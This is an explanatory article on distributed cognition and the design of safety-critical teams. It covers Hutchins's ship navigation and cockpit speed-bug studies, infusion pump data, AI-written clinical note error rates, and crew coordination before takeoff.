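# Distributed cognition and the design of safety-critical teams that include software agents

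## What distributed cognition claims

Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science that studies remembering, computing and checking in whole working groups, including their instruments and records, and not only in individuals. Its main developer is the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, and it got its present name in the mid-1980s. Hutchins and his colleagues developed it largely by observing ships' bridges and airline cockpits, where people depend on each other and on their equipment to stay alive. Engineers now add software to such teams, and they can use the approach to describe what a team was doing before the software arrived.

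The standard example is the navigation team of the USS *Palau*, a US Navy helicopter transport ship, as it moves through San Diego harbor. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) made up the names of the ship and its crew but transcribed their talk from audio recordings. Most of the time one sailor can navigate a large ship alone. Near land, the calculations may be more than one person can manage, and a team takes over (Seifert and Hutchins, *Learning from Error*).

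In *Review Symposium*, a set of reviews of the book, Keller and Bazerman (1996) describe a team of up to ten people who repeated the same cycle about every three minutes. Someone announced over the intercom when to take the sightings. Two sailors on opposite sides of the ship used alidades, which are telescopic sights with a compass scale in view, to sight three landmarks between them and read the bearing of each, its direction from the ship in degrees. They reported the bearings over the intercom to a recorder on the bridge, who wrote them in a log and repeated them aloud. The plotter set each bearing on a protractor with a movable arm, lined the tool up with the landmark printed on the chart, and drew a pencil line. Meanwhile, another sailor measured the depth of the water, and the navigator and an assistant supervised the team and passed orders to the helmsman.

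The ship had to be somewhere on each pencil line, so two lines were enough to fix its position. In algebra, with the ship at (x, y), a landmark at (a, b) and a bearing β measured clockwise from north, each sighting gives

(x − a) cos β = (y − b) sin β

and two sightings give two equations in two unknowns. Nobody on the *Palau* solved any equations. The plotter got the same answer with a pencil, and drew a third line as a check, because three lines almost never meet exactly and the size of the little triangle between them shows how good the fix is. A large one means trouble somewhere between the landmark and the chart. Hutchins, in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, remarks that a navigator's anxiety grows in proportion to the triangle. The team also had to guess where the ship would be three minutes later and pick landmarks whose lines would cross there at steep angles, since a small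 error in a bearing moves a shallow crossing a long way.

No single person clearly computed the ship's position. Seifert and Hutchins observed that for the sailor at the alidade, a bearing could be no more than three digits read from a scale, and the plotter had to turn those digits back into a direction. The navigator understood the whole procedure but worked mainly from what other people had written on the chart and in the log. The plotter ended up knowing where the ship was, but that doesn't mean the plotter produced the answer. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, quotes Hutchins's earlier formulation that each step is trivial for the person who does it, and that the steps in the right order make up the computation.

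### Where the thinking system ends

*Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) bases the theory on two principles. One concerns the unit of analysis, the system whose thinking a researcher describes. Psychologists have traditionally chosen one person. The paper instead includes all the elements that work together to carry out a process, whether or not they are inside one person's head or even in one room. For the position fix, the unit includes the sailors, the alidades, the intercom, the log and the chart. Hollan and colleagues accept that the individual is the right unit for some other tasks.

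Analysts still have to decide where the system ends, since the Navy's chart printers also contributed to the fix. Hutchins (2001), in *Cognition, Distributed*, borrows the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's rule that the boundary should leave nothing inexplicable, which usually means placing it where little information crosses. The rule is rough because, as Blomberg points out, the telephone circuit between the bearing takers and the bridge is itself a narrow channel, so a boundary based strictly on information traffic might divide the team. The team on the *Palau* counts as one unit because explaining how a fix appears on the chart every three minutes requires including the people who took the bearings. Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, argues for finding a system's boundaries case by case and expects them to shift during the work.

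The other principle widens the range of events that count as cognitive. A representation is anything that carries information for the task, such as a spoken number, the position of a dial, a line on a chart or a memory. Each representation is held in some medium, such as speech, paper or a person's head. In the fix cycle, a sailor reads the direction of a landmark from the alidade's scale and says it aloud. The direction is then written in the log and finally drawn as a pencil line. This movement of information from one representation to the next, usually with a change of form, is called propagation. Hutchins calls it computation whether it happens inside or outside a head. The same analysis applies to a cockpit, where a crew remembers its landing speeds partly by handling objects and talking to each other.

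Readers of the book have disagreed about how much this leaves for the individual mind to do. Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science writing in the same symposium, took its main message to be that cognition has nothing to do with minds or individuals. Hutchins put it more mildly, making no special commitment about what sort of computing goes on inside people except that it is part of a larger system. That leaves plenty of room for individual skill. For example, a sailor who cannot find the right water tower among the buildings on shore will hold up everyone else.

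A functional system is the set of people and things that come together for one task. Its parts change from moment to moment. While a sailor looks for a landmark, the important parts are the shoreline, the sight and a remembered description, and a few seconds later they are a hairline and a scale. Different sets of people can also do the same job. *Piloting*, a chapter of the navigation manual known as Bowditch, explains that a military navigator may have bearing takers and someone to record each entry, while a civilian must often take the bearings and plot them alone.

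Micronesian navigators do without a chart. They follow the movement of islands along the route against the rising and setting of stars, and where no suitable island exists they imagine one. To compare such methods, Hutchins used the levels of description proposed by the vision scientist David Marr, who separated what a system has to work out from the representations and physical parts it uses to do so. All known technical forms of human navigation work out the same thing, but they use different representations and parts. This matters to anyone thinking of replacing a crew member with a program, because a different set of parts can do the same job but also determines what else happens along the way. For example, the civilian who works alone has no recorder to repeat each number aloud, so no one else has a chance to hear a wrong one.

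### People, tools and time

Hollan and colleagues distinguish three ways in which cognitive processes can be distributed. They may be spread across the members of a group, they may involve coordination between what is in a person's head and structure in the surroundings, and they may extend through time, so that the products of earlier events change later ones. The position fix involves all three at once, which makes it a good but slightly confusing example.

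How cognition is distributed across people depends on who talks to whom. Hollan and colleagues call social organization a form of cognitive architecture because it largely determines how information flows through a group. On a warship, rank and seating plan partly determine this flow. Hutchins concludes that a group can have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from knowing its members individually, much as a division of labor can make a workshop more productive than its workers' skills would suggest. He also warns that a group does not always think better than one person.

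For coordination between head and surroundings, take a ship that covers 1,500 yards in three minutes. How fast is it going? Most people would reach for paper, convert the yards to nautical miles and the minutes to hours, and divide. An experienced navigator sees at once that the answer is 15 knots, because the speed in knots equals the number of hundreds of yards covered in three minutes. The trick works because a nautical mile is roughly 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour:

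speed in knots ≈ yards × 20 ÷ 2,000 = yards ÷ 100

If the ship covers 4,000 yards in seven minutes, the rule does not help, so the navigator uses a nomogram, a printed figure with separate logarithmic scales for distance, time and speed. A straightedge laid across the known distance and time crosses the speed scale at the answer, about 17 knots. Logarithms turn division into subtraction, and the spacing of the scales does the subtraction, so the navigator only has to line up the straightedge and read a number.

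Hutchins, who uses both examples, thinks such tools give people a different task to do, and that it is wrong to say, as people often do, that they amplify the mind. A navigator with a nomogram gets the result of a calculation without doing algebra, by matching patterns and moving an object, which people are good at. The possible mistakes also change. Slips that are easy to make in algebra cannot happen on the nomogram, though I would not expect any printed scale to protect against a careless reading.

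Distribution through time is the least visible of these. Surveyors fixed the landmarks on the chart long before the *Palau* sailed, and whoever drew up the nomogram had already done most of the calculation for anyone who later used it to find a speed. Earlier work also carries forward within a single watch. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a summary of Hutchins's study, notes that each new instrument reading replaces the last, while the chart keeps a permanent record. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, which summarizes a 1990 chapter by Hutchins, links the speed rule to the habit of measuring every three minutes. With fixes at that interval, the distance between two pencil marks gives the speed with almost no calculation. However, Hollan and colleagues add that a culture's tools can blind people to other ways of doing the job.

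### Watching people work

Hutchins came to the subject by accident. In November 1980 he was aboard a Navy ship to study how its crew ran the steam engines. After most of a week below the waterline, he went up to the bridge for the last few hours, partly for the fresh air. He recorded 61 engine and helm commands in 75 minutes, but the navigation team held his attention. When he began a proper study in 1984, he still meant to examine how individuals think. He realized how much of the thinking was shared among the team only after his first period at sea.

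This gave rise to cognitive ethnography, the close observation of how people use what they know in their ordinary work. Researchers interview people, record audio and video, and take part in the work. They attend mostly to events, and silence can matter as much as speech. They also have to learn the trade, because an outsider will not know which glances at which instruments are meaningful. Hutchins, for example, had navigated racing yachts. He and Seifert watched teams on several ships during real operations, recording audio on two ships and both audio and video on another.

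Airspeed displays show what designers can miss without such work. The old instrument was a round dial whose obvious purpose was to tell the pilot a number. Hutchins studied manuals, interviewed pilots, watched them fly and joined their training, and found that they seldom thought of the speed as a number. They used the layout of the dial to compare their actual speed with the speeds they wanted. Digital displays with a moving tape lacked the features that made this possible, and Boeing later put a copy of the old dial on the screen of the 737-700.

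Hollan and colleagues concede that field data often leave several explanations open, and they want experiments to follow. Hutchins later accepted the criticism that he wrote almost nothing in his book about the navigators' bodies, including their gestures and handling of tools. The paper charts in it are also out of date now. Hutchins says that no experiment could prove or disprove the distributed perspective itself, because it is a way of looking and makes no empirical claims. Experiments can disprove particular hypotheses within it, such as the claim that a crew will miss more errors if it stops reading numbers aloud. Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues (2018), in *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, sensibly conclude that such perspectives help researchers decide where to look, and that explanation begins when someone works out the mechanism. A designer should expect only that guidance from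 the theory, and philosophers' objections to calling a team a thinker do not much affect this use of it.

Distributed cognition is easy to confuse with two related ideas. The extended mind thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers put forward in 1998, holds that an individual's mind sometimes includes things outside the body. Distributed cognition does not assume that thinking is centered on an individual, and it applies to all thinking, including what happens among the parts of one brain. A joint cognitive system, a term associated with the engineers Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, is a set of people and machines treated as one system and judged by how well it keeps control of a situation. Hutchins focuses instead on how information moves.

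### From instruments to software agents

The chart on the *Palau* held the lines the plotter drew, and the depth gauge showed a number that the crew had to interpret. A software agent is a program that interprets a situation, chooses what to do, and acts or advises without a person directing each step. Suppose an agent took the plotter's place and received three bearings, with one line passing a quarter of a mile from where the other two cross. The agent might ask for another sighting, discard the odd bearing and rely on radar, or advise the helmsman to slow down. Each response depends on a different interpretation of the same three bearings, and a navigator who saw only the finished fix would not know which interpretation the agent had chosen.

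Some machines are borderline cases because they calculate or act without deciding what the situation calls for. A satellite receiver calculates a position by itself but doesn't select the next action. A simple autopilot moves the rudder, but only to hold a heading that a person has set.

In late 2026 the most capable software agents run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can produce writing, computer code and commands to other programs. They work alone or in large groups, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But such tasks are poor preparation for working with nine other people on a three-minute cycle in a narrow channel.

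Not everyone accepts the word "agent" here. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that people should see large models primarily as a technology for drawing on information that other humans have accumulated. On that view, a model is much like a chart. But their argument is about the model alone, and a team works with the whole system built around it. A model that only answers the navigator's questions serves as a reference book. Whether or not it is intelligent, the same model becomes an agent in the sense that matters on a bridge if it receives a feed of bearings, has standing orders to watch for trouble and can contact the helmsman.

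An observer can trace what goes into such a program and what comes out, just as Hutchins did with the plotter. The processing in between is harder to set aside than it was in 1995, when each step was trivial for the person who did it. In May 2024 Hutchins himself took up a one-month writing residency at the Paris Institute for Advanced Study (Paris IAS), with a project that returned to inner processing, but in people. According to Paris IAS's *Edwin Hutchins*, the project would study processes inside and outside a person together, replace the old symbol-manipulating model of the inner processes with one based on generative AI, and stress how cultural practices shape both. *Distributed cognition and cognitive ethnography meet generative artificial intelligence*, the Paris IAS announcement of his talk, describes the combination of these elements, not the individual elements, as new. The proposal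 does not discuss which jobs on a bridge a program should do, or who should check its work.

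## How information is stored and passed on

Pilots landing an airliner need to know a handful of speeds at moments when they have little attention to spare. They work the speeds out about half an hour earlier, so the numbers have to be stored until they are needed. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins describes how this is done in a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet with two pilots. He took the procedures from a major airline's operations manual and calls his account somewhat stylized. But he also held a commercial pilot's certificate and had observed more than 100 flights from the cockpit, and he never saw a crew fail to compute and set its approach speeds.

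### Landing speeds in an MD-80

Engineers shape an airliner's wing for fast flight. If the airplane flies too slowly the wing can no longer hold it up, which pilots call a stall, and a stall near the ground is very dangerous. For slow flight the crew extends slats from the front edge of the wing and flaps from the back. At the stall, the most lift the wing can produce just equals the airplane's weight, so

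stall speed = √(2W ÷ ρSC)

where W is the weight, ρ the density of the air, S the area of the wing and C a number for how much lift its shape can give. Slats and flaps increase S and C, so the airplane can fly more slowly. Extra weight has the opposite effect.

Each wing setting therefore has a minimum maneuvering speed, which leaves a safe margin above the stall speed. Fast air puts heavy loads on the flaps, so crews can't fully extend them early and have to make each change close to the right speed. The landing speed, called the reference speed or Vref, is a compromise, because a fast airplane responds well to its controls but needs more runway and braking.

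Nobody in the cockpit takes a square root. The MD-80 carries a booklet of printed cards, usually one for every 2,000 pounds of weight, and this is the card for 122,000 pounds:

| Wing setting | Minimum maneuvering speed (knots) | Landing speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| Flaps up, slats in | 227 | |
| Flaps up, slats out | 177 | |
| Flaps 11°, slats out | 155 | |
| Flaps 15°, slats out | 152 | |
| Flaps 28°, slats out | 142 | 132 |
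| Flaps 40°, slats out | 137 | 128 |

At any moment one pilot flies while the other handles the radio, the aircraft systems and the checklists. The second pilot, whom many airlines now call the pilot monitoring, starts the process by reading the airplane's gross weight from the fuel panel. In Hutchins's example the panel shows 121,600 pounds, and the monitoring pilot opens the booklet to the 122,000-pound card, so the booklet's position now represents the weight. Since each card lists a weight and its speeds together, anyone who picks the right weight also gets the right speeds. By the square-root rule, using the next card up would change the 132-knot landing speed by only about one knot, but using a card 20,000 pounds too light would lower it by about 11.

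The monitoring pilot then posts the card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud, and the flying pilot reads them back. As they do this, each pilot slides four black markers, known as speed bugs, around the rim of a round airspeed dial to 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots. The pilots have now turned printed speeds into speech and marker positions. The markers show only four of the eight speeds on the card, which stays in view for the others.

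Ten or fifteen minutes later the airplane begins to slow, and the needle on the dial moves counterclockwise toward the first marker. When it gets close, the flying pilot calls out the name of the next wing setting. The monitoring pilot moves a handle to the label with that name, which moves the slats and changes the wing's shape. The information passes from the gap between the needle and the marker to a spoken name, then to the position of the handle, and finally to the position of the slats.

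For the final approach, the pilots use a different marker to show the target speed, an orange one inside the instrument that they call the salmon bug. At 500 feet above the airfield, the monitoring pilot must report how far the actual speed is from the target, and after that must speak up whenever the difference exceeds five knots. The pilot can check the five-knot limit without subtracting, because the base of the salmon bug covers about ten knots on that part of the scale. If the needle points at any part of the base, the speed is within five knots of the target.

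No designer planned this. The engineer who wrote the specifications for a similar indicator on the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that they gave no width for the base of the marker. The drawings showed it just fitting between the ten-knot ticks, so that pilots could find it easily and it would never hide more than one large tick.

### What the markers change

A speed bug is a marker on the airspeed dial that changes the pilot's task. Without the bugs, a pilot would have to remember that 152 knots goes with 15 degrees of flap, read the needle as a number and compare the two. With them, the pilot judges by eye how close the needle is to a marker. The pilot's memory for numbers is no better than before, so Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call a speed bug a memory aid, as most people would. For the same reason, he would not say that a nomogram amplifies the mind.

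The pilots still need some memory. The wing settings aren't labeled on the dial, so they have to know what each marker means. They also have to remember each figure between reading it on the card and setting it on the dial, and swapping two digits is probably the most common mistake at that point. But they do this during a quiet part of the flight, and they need to remember less during the later, busier part.

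*Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* reports an experiment with a very similar change of task. Nurses in a simulated chemotherapy clinic injected drugs by hand over a set period while other people interrupted them. They normally had to remember the starting time and calculate how much time had passed, but they made significantly fewer mistakes when they could look at a simple visual timer. Hutchins offers no such comparison for speed bugs, so the nursing result is useful support, although it comes from a different job and device.

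A display can also take over part of a calculation without taking over all of it. Hutchins, in *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, describes what happens when a controller tells a crew to be down to a certain altitude by a certain point on the route. In an older airliner such as the DC-10, a pilot works out

rate of descent = height to lose ÷ (distance ÷ ground speed)

A controller might tell a pilot to descend 12,000 feet by a point on the route 30 nautical miles ahead. At 300 knots, the airplane will reach that point in six minutes, so it must descend at 2,000 feet a minute. The pilot can follow the instruction without doing this arithmetic. Boeing's moving-map display shows a green arc where the airplane will reach the selected altitude if it keeps its present speed and rate of descent, and the pilot adjusts the descent until the arc falls short of the point.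 The aircraft's computer could not have solved the problem alone, because it has no representation of the controller's instruction to reach that altitude by that point.

### Comparing the media

The same landing speed passes through at least four media on its way to the flaps, and they have quite different properties.

| Medium | How long it lasts | Who can reach it | Sense | What disturbs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
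| Printed card | For the life of the aircraft, and open at one page for the whole approach | Both pilots | Sight | Opening the wrong page or losing the booklet |
| Spoken number | Only while someone is saying it | Anyone who is listening | Hearing | Other talk, or a listener who is busy |
| Marker on the dial | Until someone moves it | Its own pilot at a glance, the other by looking across | Sight, without reading a number | Very little |
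| Pilot's memory | Nobody can say exactly | That pilot alone, until he or she speaks | None | Interruptions and other numbers |

Speech can do two things that the printed card cannot, even though it vanishes at once. On the final approach, the flying pilot's eyes are fully occupied, and a phrase such as "five knots fast" conveys the speed without the pilot having to look. Earlier, when the monitoring pilot reads the speeds aloud, the sound also signals that it is time to set the markers.

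A conversation with air traffic control may make a pilot forget a speed, but it won't move a speed marker, so the crew can set the markers long before they need them. However, if a pilot reads 152 and sets 125, the marker holds the wrong speed just as securely, which is one reason the final checklist requires both pilots to compare their markers with each other's and with the card.

Crews also store information in equipment not designed for that purpose. Hollan and colleagues report that pilots routinely display the test pattern on the weather radar to remind themselves that a final fuel transfer is under way. Only observation would uncover this habit, and a designer unaware of it might remove the test pattern without realizing that pilots use it as a reminder.

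### The airspeed tape

Many pilots disliked the airspeed tape, the digital replacement for the round dial, and had trouble explaining why. The tape is a vertical strip of numbers that slides past a fixed box showing the current speed. It is accurate and easy to read, and by the usual standards of display design it should have worked as well as the dial.

Hutchins attributes their discomfort to the loss of two features of the dial. The dial always showed the airplane's full range of speeds, so pilots could see where their current speed lay within it. Its needle also pointed in a different direction at different speeds, so pilots could tell fast from slow out of the corner of an eye. A tape looks much the same at 130 knots as at 250. Pilots can still compare their speed with a target on the tape, but it is harder to compare it with the airplane's safe limits, and they have to look straight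 at the tape to learn much from it. Hutchins mentions at least one fatal accident that others had linked to a loss of speed awareness with a digital tape, but he gives no details, so it is hard to know how much the display contributed.

He designed a new tape instead of recommending a return to dials. It always shows the current safe range of speeds, and the speed box moves up and down within that range, so its position gives pilots the information the needle used to give. The design also keeps the strengths of digital displays, such as labeling target speeds automatically and showing acceleration. Hollan and colleagues wanted to follow this with an experiment tracking pilots' eyes as they used the alternative displays. That was the right test to propose because the claim about the corner of the eye rested on observing and interviewing pilots. Tapes in service today commonly have colored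 bands for speeds that are too low or too high. These help near the limits, but a band appears only when it falls within the short section of the scale being displayed.

### Errors in calculating speeds

Crews also calculate speeds for takeoff. V1 is the highest speed at which they can still stop on the remaining runway, the rotation speed is the one at which the pilot raises the nose, and V2 is the speed for a safe climb if an engine fails. All three depend on the airplane's weight, which takes more steps to work out than it does on landing. In *A socio-technical analysis of functional properties in a joint cognitive system*, Adriaensen, Patriarca and colleagues (2019) explain that the takeoff weight combines the zero-fuel weight, which is the weight of the loaded airplane without its fuel, with the weight of the fuel. Ground staff provide the first number, and the second comes from the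 fuel gauges.

Teaching material from NASA describes two ways to turn these numbers into speeds. In the first, the crew types the zero-fuel weight into the flight management system, the computer that holds the route and performance data. This computer adds the weight of the fuel, and the crew uses the total to find the speeds and types them in. In the second, the crew enters the takeoff weight into an electronic flight bag, a portable computer that calculates the speeds, and then copies them into the flight management system by hand. Either way, people retype numbers between devices, and each time they may get a digit wrong.

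On March 12, 2003, a Singapore Airlines Boeing 747 with 369 passengers took off from Auckland, New Zealand. According to Defense Daily's *Transcription Mistake Led to Tailstrike Accident*, someone had entered a 2 instead of a 3 on the bug card, the sheet on which the crew wrote its takeoff figures. New Zealand's investigators found that the crew had used a weight 100 tonnes too low, which gave a rotation speed 33 knots below the required 163. The flight management computer displayed very different speeds, but Aviation Today (2004) reports that the crew did not work out why and entered the card's speeds, which the computer accepted. The tail dragged along the runway before the airplane lifted off with difficulty. The crew landed safely back at Auckland, and repairs took weeks.

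Such a large mistake is hard to see partly because a wrong weight still produces a complete set of speeds that are consistent with each other. If both pilots copy them correctly, their dials will agree too. The speeds could also be right for another flight, since the same 747 might weigh 100 tonnes less tomorrow. And the crew can't feel the weight until the pilot tries to lift the nose.

A comparison helps only if the second number reached the cockpit by a different route. This is easy on the MD-80, where the fuel panel displays the weight a few inches above the spot where crews normally post the speed card. The Auckland crew also had two numbers to compare, but a conflict between numbers does not show which one is wrong, so someone has to check the paper that came with the load. Software could at least have required this check. A computer that has calculated one rotation speed and then receives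 one 33 knots lower has enough information to reject the entry or prompt for the weight again.

*How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* argues that Hutchins's approach improves on studies of individual pilots but still falls short of describing the cockpit as a joint cognitive system. The Auckland takeoff suggests one gap in his account. Hutchins explains very well how information about speeds moves through the cockpit when the crew carries out every step, but he says much less about how hurried people choose between two sets of numbers.

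### From a drug order to a pump to a record

In an intensive care unit, many patients receive drugs continuously through an infusion pump, which pushes fluid into a vein at a set rate. For *Understanding Infusion Administration in the ICU through Distributed Cognition*, Rajkomar and Blandford (2012) observed and interviewed nurses who used these pumps and mapped how information moved through the unit. They found that the work of managing an infusion was spread across the nurses, the devices and the unit's layout, much as Hutchins had found in cockpits.

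A doctor often orders a drug as a dose for each kilogram of body weight, while a basic pump needs a volume per hour. The conversion is

rate in mL per hour = dose × body weight × 60 ÷ concentration

with the dose in micrograms per kilogram per minute and the concentration in micrograms per milliliter. For a 70-kilogram patient who needs 5 micrograms per kilogram per minute from a bag holding 1,600 micrograms per milliliter, the pump should run at about 13 milliliters an hour. The first conventional pumps took only the final figure, as *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* explains. Newer "smart" pumps have a built-in library of drugs with standard concentrations and safe dose ranges, and an alarm sounds if a nurse programs something outside them. An unlinked smart pump can therefore catch a dose that would be strange for anyone. It cannot catch a normal dose that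 happens to be different from the one the doctor ordered.

After starting the pump, the nurse enters the dose in the patient's record. The pump also keeps a log, so the hospital has three accounts of the same infusion, in the order, the nurse's entry and the pump's log. Ni, Lingren and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating and Evaluating the Data Quality and Utility of Smart Pump Information*, compared all three for nine high-risk drugs and feeds in the newborn intensive care unit of a children's hospital in Cincinnati. A research coordinator and two physicians went through 2,307 orders, 10,575 entries by staff and 23,397 entries from pump logs, looking for any dose or rate that did not match the order in force at the time.

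The reviewers found 321 mismatches in the staff's entries and 682 in the pump logs, with little overlap. The difference was greatest for some of the strongest drugs. For morphine, the staff's entries contained 13 mismatches and the pump logs 150. Pumps make many more entries than nurses do, which explains some of the difference, but the rate of mismatches per entry was also three times as high. In 126 cases the pump log showed more than double the ordered dose. Not all the mismatches were mistakes in treatment, because the reviewers also counted cases where a doctor changed the dose aloud and the written order followed more than 30 minutes later, even when the baby had received the right amount.

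The pump logs also had a serious weakness. They recorded exactly what the pumps delivered, but many entries didn't reliably identify the drug or the patient. In 2014, 29 percent of the entries lacked a valid patient number or the name of the drug, and in 2016, 34 percent did. Staff typed the patient numbers into the pumps by hand, and they left out digits, entered a name instead, or used the number of the hospital visit. Ni and colleagues excluded these entries because they couldn't match them to an order.

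Hospitals can remove much of this retyping by connecting the pump to the electronic record. In *Optimising ePrescribing in hospitals through the interoperability of systems and processes*, a manager at a US hospital describes how the details of an order for heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, now go straight to the pump. The nurse only has to accept the drug, concentration and rate instead of entering them. Chin, Donovan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Smart Pump Interoperability with an Electronic Medical Record System*, found significantly fewer mismatches between order and pump after a hospital connected the two. But a linked pump will also match a wrong order, and a nurse who may now only have to press a button has fewer chances to notice something odd than one who entered three values.

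For *The devil is in the detail*, Furniss, Dean Franklin and Blandford (2019) spent 37 hours in an intensive care unit that had linked its infusion pumps to the patient record, and watched staff give 23 infusions. They concluded that the link both contributed to safety and compromised it, with new risks for staff to manage at the bedside. An earlier observational study, *Effects of CPOE on ICU Workflow*, found similar problems at the ordering stage, after an intensive care unit made doctors enter all orders by computer. Staff had to do more work to coordinate with each other, and new kinds of error became possible. The study attributes this partly to software designed as if people carry out an order one step after another.

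### Notes and summaries written by AI

In the cockpit and at the pump, each change of form has one correct result. If the card shows 152, the pilot should say 152 and the marker should go to 152, and anyone can compare them. Much newer software summarizes information instead. An AI note-taker transcribes a conversation between a doctor and a patient, then uses a language model to write the clinical note. Similar programs condense a long record into a page for the next shift. Many different notes would be acceptable for the same conversation, so a checker has to decide what mattered in it and can't just match the note against the original.

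In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check notes written by language models against transcripts, sentence by sentence. Several of the researchers worked at Tortus, a company that makes a note-taker. The clinicians found invented content in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47 percent). They judged that the notes had wrongly left out the content of 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45 percent). They rated 44 percent of the inventions and about 17 percent of the omissions as major, meaning that the error could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it.

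Those percentages look small because they are rates per sentence. If inventions fell at random, a note of 30 sentences would have a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36

of containing at least one. In practice they probably cluster, so the share of affected notes would be lower and some notes would have several. The omission rate needs the opposite correction. Transcripts are full of greetings and small talk that no note should include, so the notes must have lost more than 3.45 percent of the useful sentences. People leave things out of notes too, and the researchers report that better prompts and workflows brought major errors below published rates for human note-takers. Language models have also improved since then, so these figures are a poor guide to the best current products. They are more useful for showing what a buyer should ask a vendor to measure.

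Inventions and omissions also call for different checks. The doctor who was in the room may notice an invented symptom because it appears in the note. A nurse who comes on duty six hours later and reads only the note cannot discover that a symptom was left out, so the designer should make it easy to get from the summary back to its source.

A summary should first of all show its sources. If a program had summarized the morphine infusions in Cincinnati from the nurses' entries alone, it could have reported those entries accurately and still missed most of the mismatches, which were in the pump logs. A reader needs to see that the program used the nurses' entries, and that it had no pump data or could not match the data to the patient.

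When a program writes a patient summary, the summary should give the time at which someone took each measurement. The time at the top shows only when the program wrote the summary, and a sentence such as "blood pressure is stable on the current dose" might rest on a reading from ten minutes ago or from last night.

The original wording is easiest to lose, because the program is designed to shorten and tidy it. A patient who says "I take them most days, I think" may appear in the note as someone who takes the tablets as prescribed, which changes the meaning and removes the doubt. If the sentence in the note links to that moment in the recording, a doctor can hear the hesitation in a few seconds. A link to the transcript is less reliable, since speech recognition makes mistakes too. Keeping the audio means the hospital has to store and protect recordings of private conversations, but if the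 service deletes it as soon as the note is finished, there is no way to settle what the patient said.

Long before today's language models, Hollan and colleagues worked on digital objects that display their own history. One example was code marked with the place it was copied from, so that someone who found a bug in the copy could also fix the original. They also built scroll bars that showed who had edited each part of a document. The same methods would suit a clinical note, with separate marks for sentences a program wrote and sentences a person has checked.

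They also describe a flight engineer on a Boeing 727 who was explaining a fuel leak to the other pilots. For much of the time he treated the gauges on his panel as if they were the fuel system itself, but then he flicked one with his finger to get the needle to move. Readers of an AI summary need a similarly quick way to check the summary when they suspect that the problem is in it rather than in the patient.

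Links to sources matter more when one summary is used to write the next. If Monday's note contains an invented allergy and a program uses that note to write Tuesday's, a link from Tuesday's note to Monday's will lead to a sentence that seems to confirm the allergy. The link has to go back to the original conversation, where a listener would find that nobody mentioned an allergy.

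## How team members follow each other's work

People who work side by side pick up a great deal without looking for it. A team member's horizon of observation is the part of the team's work that they can see or hear. On the *Palau*, the sailors at the alidades could hear each other's reports over the intercom, but they couldn't see the pencil lines on the chart. The plotter could see the lines but not whether a sailor outside was sighting the right tower.

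Team members often use what they see and hear to help each other without being asked. According to AcaWiki, the real division of labor on the ship's bridge that Hutchins studied differed greatly from the official one, because people kept helping with each other's tasks. To help in this way, a sailor has to know the other job well enough to notice when something is wrong. The navigation team had this knowledge because its members had often worked in several of the positions.

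Open tools, which let other people see what someone is doing with them, also help. When a plotter swings the arm of the protractor toward a landmark on the chart, anyone at the table can see which landmark it is and roughly what the bearing is. If the plotter typed the same numbers into a calculator, a colleague would see only moving fingers and then a result. The calculator might be just as accurate, but nobody nearby could notice if the plotter had picked the wrong landmark.

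A team's common ground is what its members know and know that the others know. Seeing the same things is not enough to create it. Two pilots may both have seen on the gauge that fuel is low, but if neither knows that the other has seen it, each may assume that the other is dealing with the problem. People usually build common ground by talking. When one pilot mentions the low fuel and the other acknowledges it or asks a question, each knows that the other is aware of it.

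### A Boeing 727 crew looks for the taxiway

Hutchins and Tove Klausen used video of a Boeing 727 crew in a flight simulator to trace how a controller's clearance to climb passed from one crew member to the next. *The Cockpit as Multiple Activity System* (Hazlehurst, 2003) uses similar material to study the minutes before takeoff. In NASA's 727 simulator, a practicing airline crew about to leave Sacramento for Los Angeles had a little over two minutes to find the runway, set up the airplane, talk to ground control and run the Before Takeoff checklist.

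The 727 had a crew of three. The captain had to look outside because only the captain could reach the small control that steered the plane. The first officer sat beside the captain. The flight engineer sat behind the first officer, facing a panel on the side wall, and read the checklist aloud for the pilots to answer.

Ground control had told the crew to follow the center taxiway on a heading of 315 degrees. The first officer thought the taxiway was off to the right, and the captain agreed. The first officer repeated the heading, pointed out the end of the runway and said "OK." Hazlehurst takes the "OK" to mean that the search was over for the moment and the first officer was free to prepare for takeoff. The first officer then set the flaps to 15 degrees, which the engineer had worked out earlier and handed forward on a card. Seeing this apparently prompted the captain to start a separate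 set of checks that neither pilot had mentioned.

The engineer was watching and put a finger on the first item of the checklist. After six seconds with nothing to read out, the engineer turned to other paperwork, but looked up when the first officer told the captain, "I'm ready whenever you are." As the captain began to answer, the engineer was already reading out "Start levers." A pilot normally has to call for a checklist before anyone starts it, but nobody had said the word "checklist" because all three expected it to come next.

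A few items later the first officer checked the handle of the speed brake, which is a set of panels on the wings. The engineer read that item out nine seconds later. Then the captain leaned over, raised a finger toward the window and asked whether this was the taxiway. At almost the same moment the engineer called the next item, "Compass indicators." The first officer answered the captain first, advising him to keep going until they saw it, and then reported that one compass was aligned. That report answered the engineer and, in Hazlehurst's reading, also reminded the captain to check the other compass.

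Ground control radioed the crew to turn about fifteen degrees left for the center taxiway. The first officer replied with only the flight's call sign. The captain had been listening too and said, "That's it," so the first officer didn't need to relay the instruction. The engineer tried again with the single word "Compass," heard that the captain had not quite finished, and then repeated the item in full. The crew had resumed the checklist about fifteen seconds after the captain's question.

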